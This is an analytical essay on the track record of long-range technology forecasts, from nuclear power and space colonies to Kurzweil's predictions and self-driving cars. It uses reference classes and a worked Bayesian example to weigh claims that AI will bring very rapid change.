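This record makes the claim of a century of change in a decade more plausible where it depends on AI doing the work of researchers, and less plausible where it depends on new technology reaching daily life on time. The evidence about daily life is weaker than it looks. Predictions of upheaval by 2021 or 2025 can be graded only because they had short deadlines, which are the easiest to miss, and AI was much less capable when those deadlines passed. Forecasts of what happens to jobs and output once AI can do most research can't be tested yet, because AI can't yet do most research.

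## Other technologies that were expected to remake the world

Many technologies, including carbon removal and green hydrogen, worked but spread far more slowly than experts expected. Nuclear power and spaceflight are the best-known cases. The internet and solar power, by contrast, did better than some experts thought they could. A handful of famous examples can't establish how often such forecasts fail, but the reasons for each failure are fairly well known, and some apply to AI much more than others.

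### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know famine only as history and to live far longer as scientists came to understand ageing.

Strauss's speech dealt with fission, the splitting of atoms that powers today's reactors. Defenders of the industry have argued that he was thinking of fusion, on which the AEC had a secret programme, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* finds no evidence for this in his papers. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

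Strauss told his audience that he was predicting as a private person, and power companies were openly sceptical. The president of one called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would still pay for the power stations, wires and staff.

Official projections sounded more sober but were also badly wrong. The table gives them in gigawatts (GW); a large reactor produces roughly one. Bodanski (2004) reports the American figures, which were the AEC's "most likely" case. The world forecast comes from *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, two analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

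| Forecast | Predicted capacity | Actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 1990 (made in 1972) | 508 GW | 100 GW |
| United States in 2000 (made in 1972) | 1,200 GW | 98 GW |
| World in 2000 (made in 1975) | 3,600 GW | About 350 GW |

The world still had only 420 GW of nuclear power capacity at the end of 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Nuclear power supplied around 9% of the world's electricity that year, according to the World Nuclear Association (2026).

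Goodman and Krymm assumed that growth in world capacity would slow to about 16% a year, from about 29% a year over the previous decade. They also discussed problems with financing, safety and public acceptance, but their forecast was still ten times too high.

In 1962, forecasters expected the United States to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast rose to 151 GW by 1971, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. The actual figure was about 52 GW, so the earliest of these forecasts was the closest. Forecasters had raised their numbers during a boom in orders for nuclear plants, many of which were never built.

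Part of the gap came from slower growth in demand. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, report that American electricity use grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 2.9% a year over the next two decades. From 1973 to 2000, demand would have grown 8.6-fold at the faster rate and 2.2-fold at the slower one. Slower growth alone could therefore have cut the AEC's 1,200 GW to about 300 GW, with other causes accounting for the remaining threefold gap. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared several energy models from the early 1970s and found that nearly all of them also greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000. The one that came close was meant to illustrate a future powered by renewables, not to make a prediction.

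Cost accounted for most of the remaining gap. After inflation, plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per unit of capacity as those begun ten years earlier. Power companies kept underestimating costs, by about 14% even when a plant was nine-tenths finished. They had moved to very large reactors before learning much from small ones, and built most of them to individual designs. Construction took so long that lessons from one plant came too late to use in the next.

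Regulation added to the cost of nuclear power, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The average number of employees at an American nuclear plant rose from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. But regulation after the accident cannot explain why orders stopped, because American companies had placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978. There was also no physical obstacle to a country getting most of its electricity from nuclear power, since Lithuania got 80% of its electricity from two reactors in 2002.

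### Weekly flights and cities in space

Two months before the first Moon landing, the engineer Francis Clauser predicted that within a decade "the average citizen can afford a trip to the Moon". According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Max Hunter of the aircraft maker Lockheed proposed in 1970 that a reusable spacecraft flying 95 times a year could cost about $350,000 per flight.

NASA's own plans for the Space Shuttle were more modest. In 1972 it expected 581 flights by 1990, or about 48 a year, and said a fully loaded Shuttle would put cargo into orbit for $160 a pound. *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the cost at $3,500 a pound. Both figures came from the same plan, but NASA had left out the $8.1 billion needed to develop and buy the Shuttle. It had also assumed that every flight would carry the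 maximum weight, although its scheduled payloads would average only about 12% of that.

The Shuttle flew about four times a year and cost roughly $1.5 billion a flight on average, according to Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). SpaceNews reports that it never flew more than nine times in one year. Two accidents killed 14 astronauts, though NASA had assumed it would lose no more than one Shuttle in the first thousand flights.

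Frequent flights were needed to spread the fixed costs and keep the price low, but customers would book that many flights only if the price was already low. NASA never reached a flight rate and price that could sustain each other.

O’Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, relied on cheap launches for a far larger project. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, proposed rotating cylinders with farms, rivers and normal gravity, and gave the earliest dates by which people could build them:

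| Earliest date | Length of each cylinder | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1 km | 10,000 |
| 1996 | 3.2 km | 100,000–200,000 |
| 2002 | 10 km | 200,000–2 million |
| 2008 | 32 km | 200,000–20 million |

These were possibilities rather than predictions, and that July O'Neill (1974) wrote in *SSI Newsletters* that he preferred "practicality, not prophecy". He also pointed out that the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had guessed that the first orbital flight would take place in 2017, but it took place in 1957. Still, no space colony of any size exists, and only about ten people usually live in orbit.

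O'Neill's first space colony would have weighed 500,000 tonnes. He planned to get 98% of that from the Moon and launch the other 10,000 tonnes from Earth at $425 a pound, or about $5,600 a kilogram in 2018 money. In *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, the NASA engineer Jones (2018) calculated that the Shuttle cost $54,500 a kilogram, even when full and flying only to low orbit, much closer than the colony's site. At that price, launching the 10,000 tonnes would have cost about $545 billion.

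SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket has since cut the price to $2,720 a kilogram, a twentieth of the Shuttle's. The company's much larger Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that SpaceX must now show it can reuse the vehicle quickly. Carrying cargo on to O'Neill's site would cost several times more than reaching low orbit, but launch prices are no longer wildly above his assumption. Cheap launch was only one of the things his plan lacked. Nobody has mined the Moon, built a large structure from lunar metal or kept a sealed farm going in space, and nobody has found a business that would pay for a city there.

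### Molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler imagined an even more powerful technology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His "assemblers" would be machines too small to see that built things by putting molecules exactly where they were needed. They would be able to copy themselves, so they would soon be cheap, and they would "let us build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Drexler expected them to repair living cells and make spacecraft affordable.

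His best argument was that nature already does something similar. Ribosomes in living cells assemble proteins piece by piece, following genetic instructions. In 1989, IBM researchers showed that people could also move single atoms, by spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that one was impossible, because a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers. No experiment has settled the dispute, so it is unclear whether physical limits contributed to the failure. The more immediate problem is that building the first assembler would require tools almost as precise as the assembler itself. Governments spent billions on "nanotechnology", mostly on fine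 particles, coatings and electronics, which are useful but nothing like Drexler's machines.

### Medicine after the human genome

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome, the full set of human genetic instructions. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps 15 or 20 years.

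Ten years later, Nicholas Wade reported in *The New York Times* that the project had produced few new cures. In one study he described, researchers followed 19,000 women for 12 years and found that 101 genetic variants previously linked to heart disease did not help predict who would develop it. Family history was a better predictor.

Most common diseases turned out to involve a great many genes, each with a tiny effect, so there was rarely one fault to repair. The genome was a list of parts, and biologists did not know what most of them did. Even when they found a promising target, a new drug needed years of trials.

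After 25 years the results are better, though well short of the promise. The cost of reading a genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000, faster than almost anyone expected. Doctors use genetic tests to choose some cancer drugs and to diagnose rare diseases in babies. In late 2023, regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, a sickle-cell therapy with a US list price of $2.2 million. Scientists had known the molecular cause of sickle-cell disease since the 1950s but lacked a safe way to edit the cells, which the genome sequence did not provide. Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and diabetes, which Clinton said doctors would increasingly be able to cure, remain largely incurable.

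### Self-driving cars, late but real

In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Elon Musk said that October that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

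All three forecasts failed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian and California suspended its permit. Driving on an ordinary road turned out to be easier than coping with situations the car's designers had never thought of. Each of these situations is rare, but a large fleet meets some of them every day.

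Waymo, which began as a Google project, kept going. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now gives more than half a million rides a week, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Also in November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but continued its city service.

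The technology arrived within about five years of the deadlines, but the social change did not. Half a million rides is a tiny fraction of the several billion trips Americans make by car each week, and most households still own a car.

### The internet and the fax machine

The economist Paul Krugman made the opposite error in June 1998, in an article for the technology magazine *Red Herring* about why most economists' predictions are wrong. He thought economists usually expected too much of new technology, and wrote that by about 2005 everyone would see that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He later admitted that he "got it wrong". Krugman had misremembered the quotation as part of a playful piece for another magazine, but Snopes traced it to *Red Herring*.

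Krugman's reasoning concerned Metcalfe's law, which says that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. He argued that most of these connections were worthless because "most people have nothing to say to each other", so the internet's growth would slow drastically. He also expected the number of jobs for computer specialists to stop growing and then fall, according to Econlib (2014).

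BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* accepts that Krugman was completely wrong about people having nothing to say, but defends his comparison of the internet with the fax machine because productivity growth has been poor in the internet age. This defence works better for the years after 2008 than for the date in Krugman's forecast, because productivity grew faster from 1995 until about 2008. Nobody can separate the internet's contribution to that faster growth from the contribution of computers in general.

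Krugman was answering people who expected too much of the internet. The same year, the economist Rudi Dornbusch argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the boom could go on forever. *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book by James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, said the Dow Jones share index could more than triple within about five years. A recession began in 2001, and the index did not reach 36,000 until 2021. The optimists were right that the internet would reach almost everyone, but wrong to expect it to end recessions or keep productivity growing quickly.

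### Forecasts of solar power that were too low

Forecasts of solar power were too low, like Krugman's, but by more. In 2009 the world had 23 GW of solar capacity, and the IEA expected 244 GW by 2030. *The Economist* pointed out in 2024 that the world had passed that figure in 2016. By the end of 2024, capacity was more than 2,000 GW. The error is about as large as the one for nuclear power in 1975, when the forecast was too high.

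For years, the IEA's main scenarios tended to show yearly solar installations levelling off near the latest figure, but installations kept rising. Solar panels are small, identical and made in factories, so manufacturers can try an improvement within months and use it in millions of panels. The price has fallen by roughly a fifth with every doubling of total production. German subsidies created early demand, Chinese factories expanded to meet it, and the lower prices attracted customers who needed no subsidy. The Space Shuttle's planners had hoped that lower prices and higher volume would reinforce each other in the same way.

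### Which of these obstacles apply to AI

AI models are much more like solar panels than reactors. A company can copy a model immediately, put an improvement into every copy and start on the next version within months. AI of a given ability also gets cheaper to run every year, whereas nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more. But a century of progress in a decade would also take laboratories, power stations and robot factories. Some of those will be large, slow, one-off projects, and the record of such projects is a good reason to expect cost overruns.

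The projections for nuclear power and the Shuttle failed because demand was weak. Demand is not holding AI back at present, and sales by the leading AI companies have beaten nearly every forecast. Weak demand could become a problem later if companies build more data centres than customers need, since data centres, like the Shuttle, have high fixed costs.

Regulation is likely to affect AI unevenly. New drugs, vehicles and reactors need a regulator's approval before use, but proofs and computer programs don't. Rules can also change suddenly after an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but raised costs at every nuclear plant in the United States, and a serious accident involving AI could have a similar effect.

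Physical limits are the weakest objection to human-level AI, because the human brain proves that matter can be intelligent. Drexler used ribosomes as the same kind of proof for molecular assemblers, but he could not infer from them how long an assembler would take to build. Physical limits matter more for the technologies that AI researchers might try to invent.

Missing inventions delayed space colonies, assemblers and genetic medicine. AI differs from every other technology in this group because, if it matched human researchers, it could work on whatever was missing. A reactor could not design a cheaper reactor, and a genome sequence could not invent a gene-editing tool. This is the best reason to doubt that these cases are the right reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new forecast. The reason is weaker where progress depends on something people must build, test or want.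 For example, better engineers might well have made American reactors cheaper in the 1970s, but they could not have made Americans use four times as much electricity.

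## Studies that scored long-range technology forecasts

A few researchers have scored every item on lists of old forecasts, rather than picking famous examples. The share they counted as correct ranges from less than 10% to 76%, partly because they defined "correct" differently.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in a range of sciences to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" down to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "good". About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

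The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that Albright found about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. Albright suggested that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend.

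Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with a shorter list of innovations that the same book treats as less likely. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances between 17% and 83%. Anything on the main list should therefore have had a better than 83% chance, which would make them hugely overconfident.

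It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations for comparison. The eight judges also disagreed greatly, partly because some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were very vague.

### Kurzweil's law and his scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known forecaster of rapid technological change. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technology improves exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. In a 2001 essay, he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

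The figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the rate of 2000, ten at four times that rate, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress at the 2000 rate. By the same calculation, Kurzweil's law implied about 130 years of progress between 2026 and 2036. But he had no unit for progress in general, so nobody can check whether the 2000s brought 20 years' worth.

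Kurzweil's predictions for specific years are easier to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he first judged that 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct. In a later count, 127 of 147 predictions were judged correct, which is the source of his often-quoted 86% score.

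Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the collection of AI predictions, had volunteers do the judging instead. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 predictions. Nine volunteers rated 42% of those they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, rated 30% true and 57% false.

The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, which 34 volunteers rated. The volunteers rated 52% of the statements simply false, and Karnofsky notes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false and all of which concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. The statement with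 the best average rating was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

Dan Luu, the engineer who checked Ed Zitron's predictions about AI, graded Kurzweil's predictions even more strictly. He used a Wikipedia list that a business partner of Kurzweil's had cited in support of the 86% score. Of the 59 predictions he could grade, he judged four (7%) correct.

Much of the disagreement comes from wording, because interpreting Kurzweil's predictions more loosely makes more of them true but also makes them less impressive. In 2005 he told a conference that "by 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and in people's surroundings. This was literally false, but true if he meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did. IEEE Spectrum points out that smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale in 2005,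 so on that reading he had predicted very little.

Scores also depend on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though most local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, for a score of 50%. A judge who treated the sentence as one prediction would have given it zero.

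### Three writers chosen for their fiction

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned a small company, Arb Research, to score the predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose people who were famous for their fiction because forecasters who are famous for being right make a biased sample.

Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had written, and searched them for predictions. Its staff and contractors scored each prediction, and Arb offered readers $5 for every entry it changed because of their criticism. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages exclude unclear cases, and some are calculated from Karnofsky's counts.

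| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right | Share right: what technology could do | Share right: effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 51% | 35% |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would change the economy or culture. Forecasts about AI since 2016 show a similar gap. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to read documents and look at photographs, but he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. In 1949 Clarke wrote that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

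The scores are fairly rough. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Counting every unclear case as a miss would lower the overall score from 44% to 37%. Scoring also depends partly on judgment. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model and Arb had both picked out ten of the same predictions, and they agreed on the scores for seven. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, the report on Arb's study, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers' predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

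### The right technology at the wrong time

In 2013, Fye, Mullins and two colleagues published a larger study that tested whether forecasters got the date right. They collected published forecasts that each gave the year in which some technological event would happen. They counted a forecast as successful if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2004 and 2016.

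By this test, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 or more years ahead. A forecast counted as a failure if the technology arrived much earlier than predicted or never arrived. A forecast made today for 2036 would fall just inside the more successful group.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure, 76%. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, judging 87% of those about sensing, communications and other information technology correct, but only 65% of those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

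This test was easier to pass than the one Fye and colleagues used. A forecast was correct if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army used it widely. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "this may be possible if research goes well" became "this will be available". All the judges worked for an organisation that relies on such forecasts. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that the score leaves out important technologies that nobody predicted.

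The 14% and 76% figures are compatible because a technology can exist by a given date without having arrived near the year forecasters expected. Neither figure measures how many people used the technology, which is what matters for the claim that daily life will change within a decade.

### Why the record is so hard to judge

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He reviewed most of these studies and paid Mullins to carry out another, on long-range forecasts only. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

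Vagueness is the most obvious problem. Anyone can compare a 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 with a census estimate. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well only on IQ tests.

Few forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Forecasters can also score well by choosing easy questions, so a score means little without a baseline, such as the predictions of a simple trend line or a poll of educated people. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the baseline that Fye and colleagues used. Many forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because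 nobody planned to check their predictions.

One study does allow a simple comparison with chance. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20.

A commenter on the discussion page *How feasible is long range forecasting* objects to the question, saying that long-range forecasting is obviously possible in some cases and obviously impossible in others. That seems right, and a good reason not to apply a single success rate to every forecast. The clearest difference in these studies is that forecasters did well on information technology and much worse in most other fields.

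### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky thinks the record is "fine". He argues that thoughtful people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and that they look foolish mainly because they are overconfident. He also thinks AI forecasters have prepared much better than the science-fiction writers, who were mostly guessing. The AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, and trained themselves to give realistic probabilities. He says that even if they were only as accurate as Asimov, a roughly even chance of such enormous change would deserve serious attention.

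Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, because he had already argued that AI could make this century the most important in history and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker whose reports he cites as examples of good preparation.

Luu thinks the record is poor. Of the futurists on Wikipedia's list who had made enough clear predictions to score, the best got 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, though Luu scored only about half of one of his books. According to Luu, most of the futurists relied on one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, and knew too little about the subjects to which they applied those ideas. He contrasts them with people who knew one field very well. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw that the web browser would become a platform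 as important as an operating system.

Luu graded the forecasts alone and by a strict standard. He also admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison is weak evidence that deep knowledge made their forecasts more accurate.

Luu's main reply to Karnofsky is that good forecasting habits don't help if the forecast rests on a guess. Karnofsky relies partly on a report that estimates when AI will transform the world. Its model gives a 34% to 88% chance that this happens by 2100, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Luu says the report's author, who was not an expert on computer chips, had little basis for the price estimate, so attaching a precise probability to the result makes it look more certain than it is.

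Luu also accuses Karnofsky of making the record look better than it was. For example, Karnofsky used the volunteers' pooled ratings for 2019, of which 12% were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, using data that Armstrong also summarised in *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, and found that only three of the 105 came out as true. The criticism is fair, but averaging moves disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale, so it also reduces the share that come out as clearly false. That share is 30% (32 of the 105), compared with 52% of the individual ratings.

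Later evidence partly supports Luu on method. Superforecasters are good at giving realistic probabilities, but they underestimated AI's recent progress in mathematics even more than specialists did. However, if deep knowledge of a field improves forecasts, people at the leading AI companies deserve more attention, and many of them expect very fast change. But they mostly know about AI, and have no special insight into how quickly hospitals will adopt a new treatment or builders can finish a power station.

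### Choosing a reference class

Any forecast belongs to many groups of similar forecasts, each with its own success rate, and no rule determines which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

A century of change in a decade looks very unlikely if we judge it by earlier forecasts that a technology would remake the world by a certain date. Nuclear power, space colonies, molecular assemblers and genetic medicine all missed their dates, as did the human-level AI that researchers promised for the 1970s. But a list made from memory exaggerates the failure rate, because people remember spectacular failures more easily than modest forecasts that came true.

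Another possible group is the real breaks in economic growth. There have been two in roughly 12,000 years, the beginnings of farming and of industry. That is one every 600 decades, or a chance of about 0.2% in any given decade. The chance is about 6% if we count doublings of output instead of decades, because each of Hanson's earlier growth modes lasted about eight doublings and the next decade will bring about half a doubling at the present growth rate. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, though both are based on the same two events.

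The claim looks most plausible when grouped with forecasts that extend a trend in computing. *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that Moore's law predicted progress in computer chips well for nearly 50 years, although political forecasts may be of little use beyond about five. Trends in the cost and ability of AI models have also held up well since 2025. But a correct forecast of a trend doesn't show how people will use the technology. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper, but he was wrong to conclude that homes would soon have a great many of them.

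It makes sense to judge each part of the claim against a different group of forecasts. Computing forecasts are the better guide to what AI will be able to do and what it will cost, while forecasts of nuclear power are better for judging how soon new medicines and machines will reach most people.

### How far a poor record should lower belief

A poor record is a reason to trust forecasters less, but it doesn't change any evidence that other people can check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much difference a poor record makes. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

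1. Start with a reference class. Suppose it gives the claim a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19.
2. Add the fact that forecasters predict it. Suppose that forecasters with a poor record predict 60% of the revolutions that later happen, but also 40% of those that don't. Their prediction multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. If they had a good record and wrongly predicted only 10% of those that never happen, it would multiply the odds by six.
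3. Add the direct evidence, such as AI proving famous theorems and speeding up AI research. Suppose there was an 80% chance of seeing this by now if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. That multiplies the odds by four.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability. With a poor record, the odds are 1 × 1.5 × 4 to 19, or 6 to 19, which is a chance of 24%.

| | Without direct evidence | With direct evidence |
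|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the forecasters | 5% | 17% |
| Forecasters with a poor record | 7% | 24% |
| Forecasters with a good record | 24% | 56% |

In this example, learning that the forecasters have a poor record cuts the probability from 56% to 24%. A poor record can't lower it below 17%, the probability based on the direct evidence alone, unless revolutions are less likely when these forecasters predict them. The record matters even less if the forecasters based their view on the same theorems and research, because adding their view would count that evidence twice.

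The choice of reference class makes a bigger difference. For forecasters with a poor record, the final figure is 6% if the starting figure is 1% instead of 5%, and 60% if it is 20%.

The result also depends on how much more likely the direct evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. AI could prove theorems and speed up AI research even if factories, clinical trials and regulators held everything else back for decades. Suppose the present evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim were false, instead of 20%. It would then multiply the odds by only 1.3, and the 24% would fall to just under 10%. Evidence that new drugs were reaching patients several times faster than before, or that robots were building factories with little human help, would raise the odds much more, because neither would be likely if those obstacles remained.
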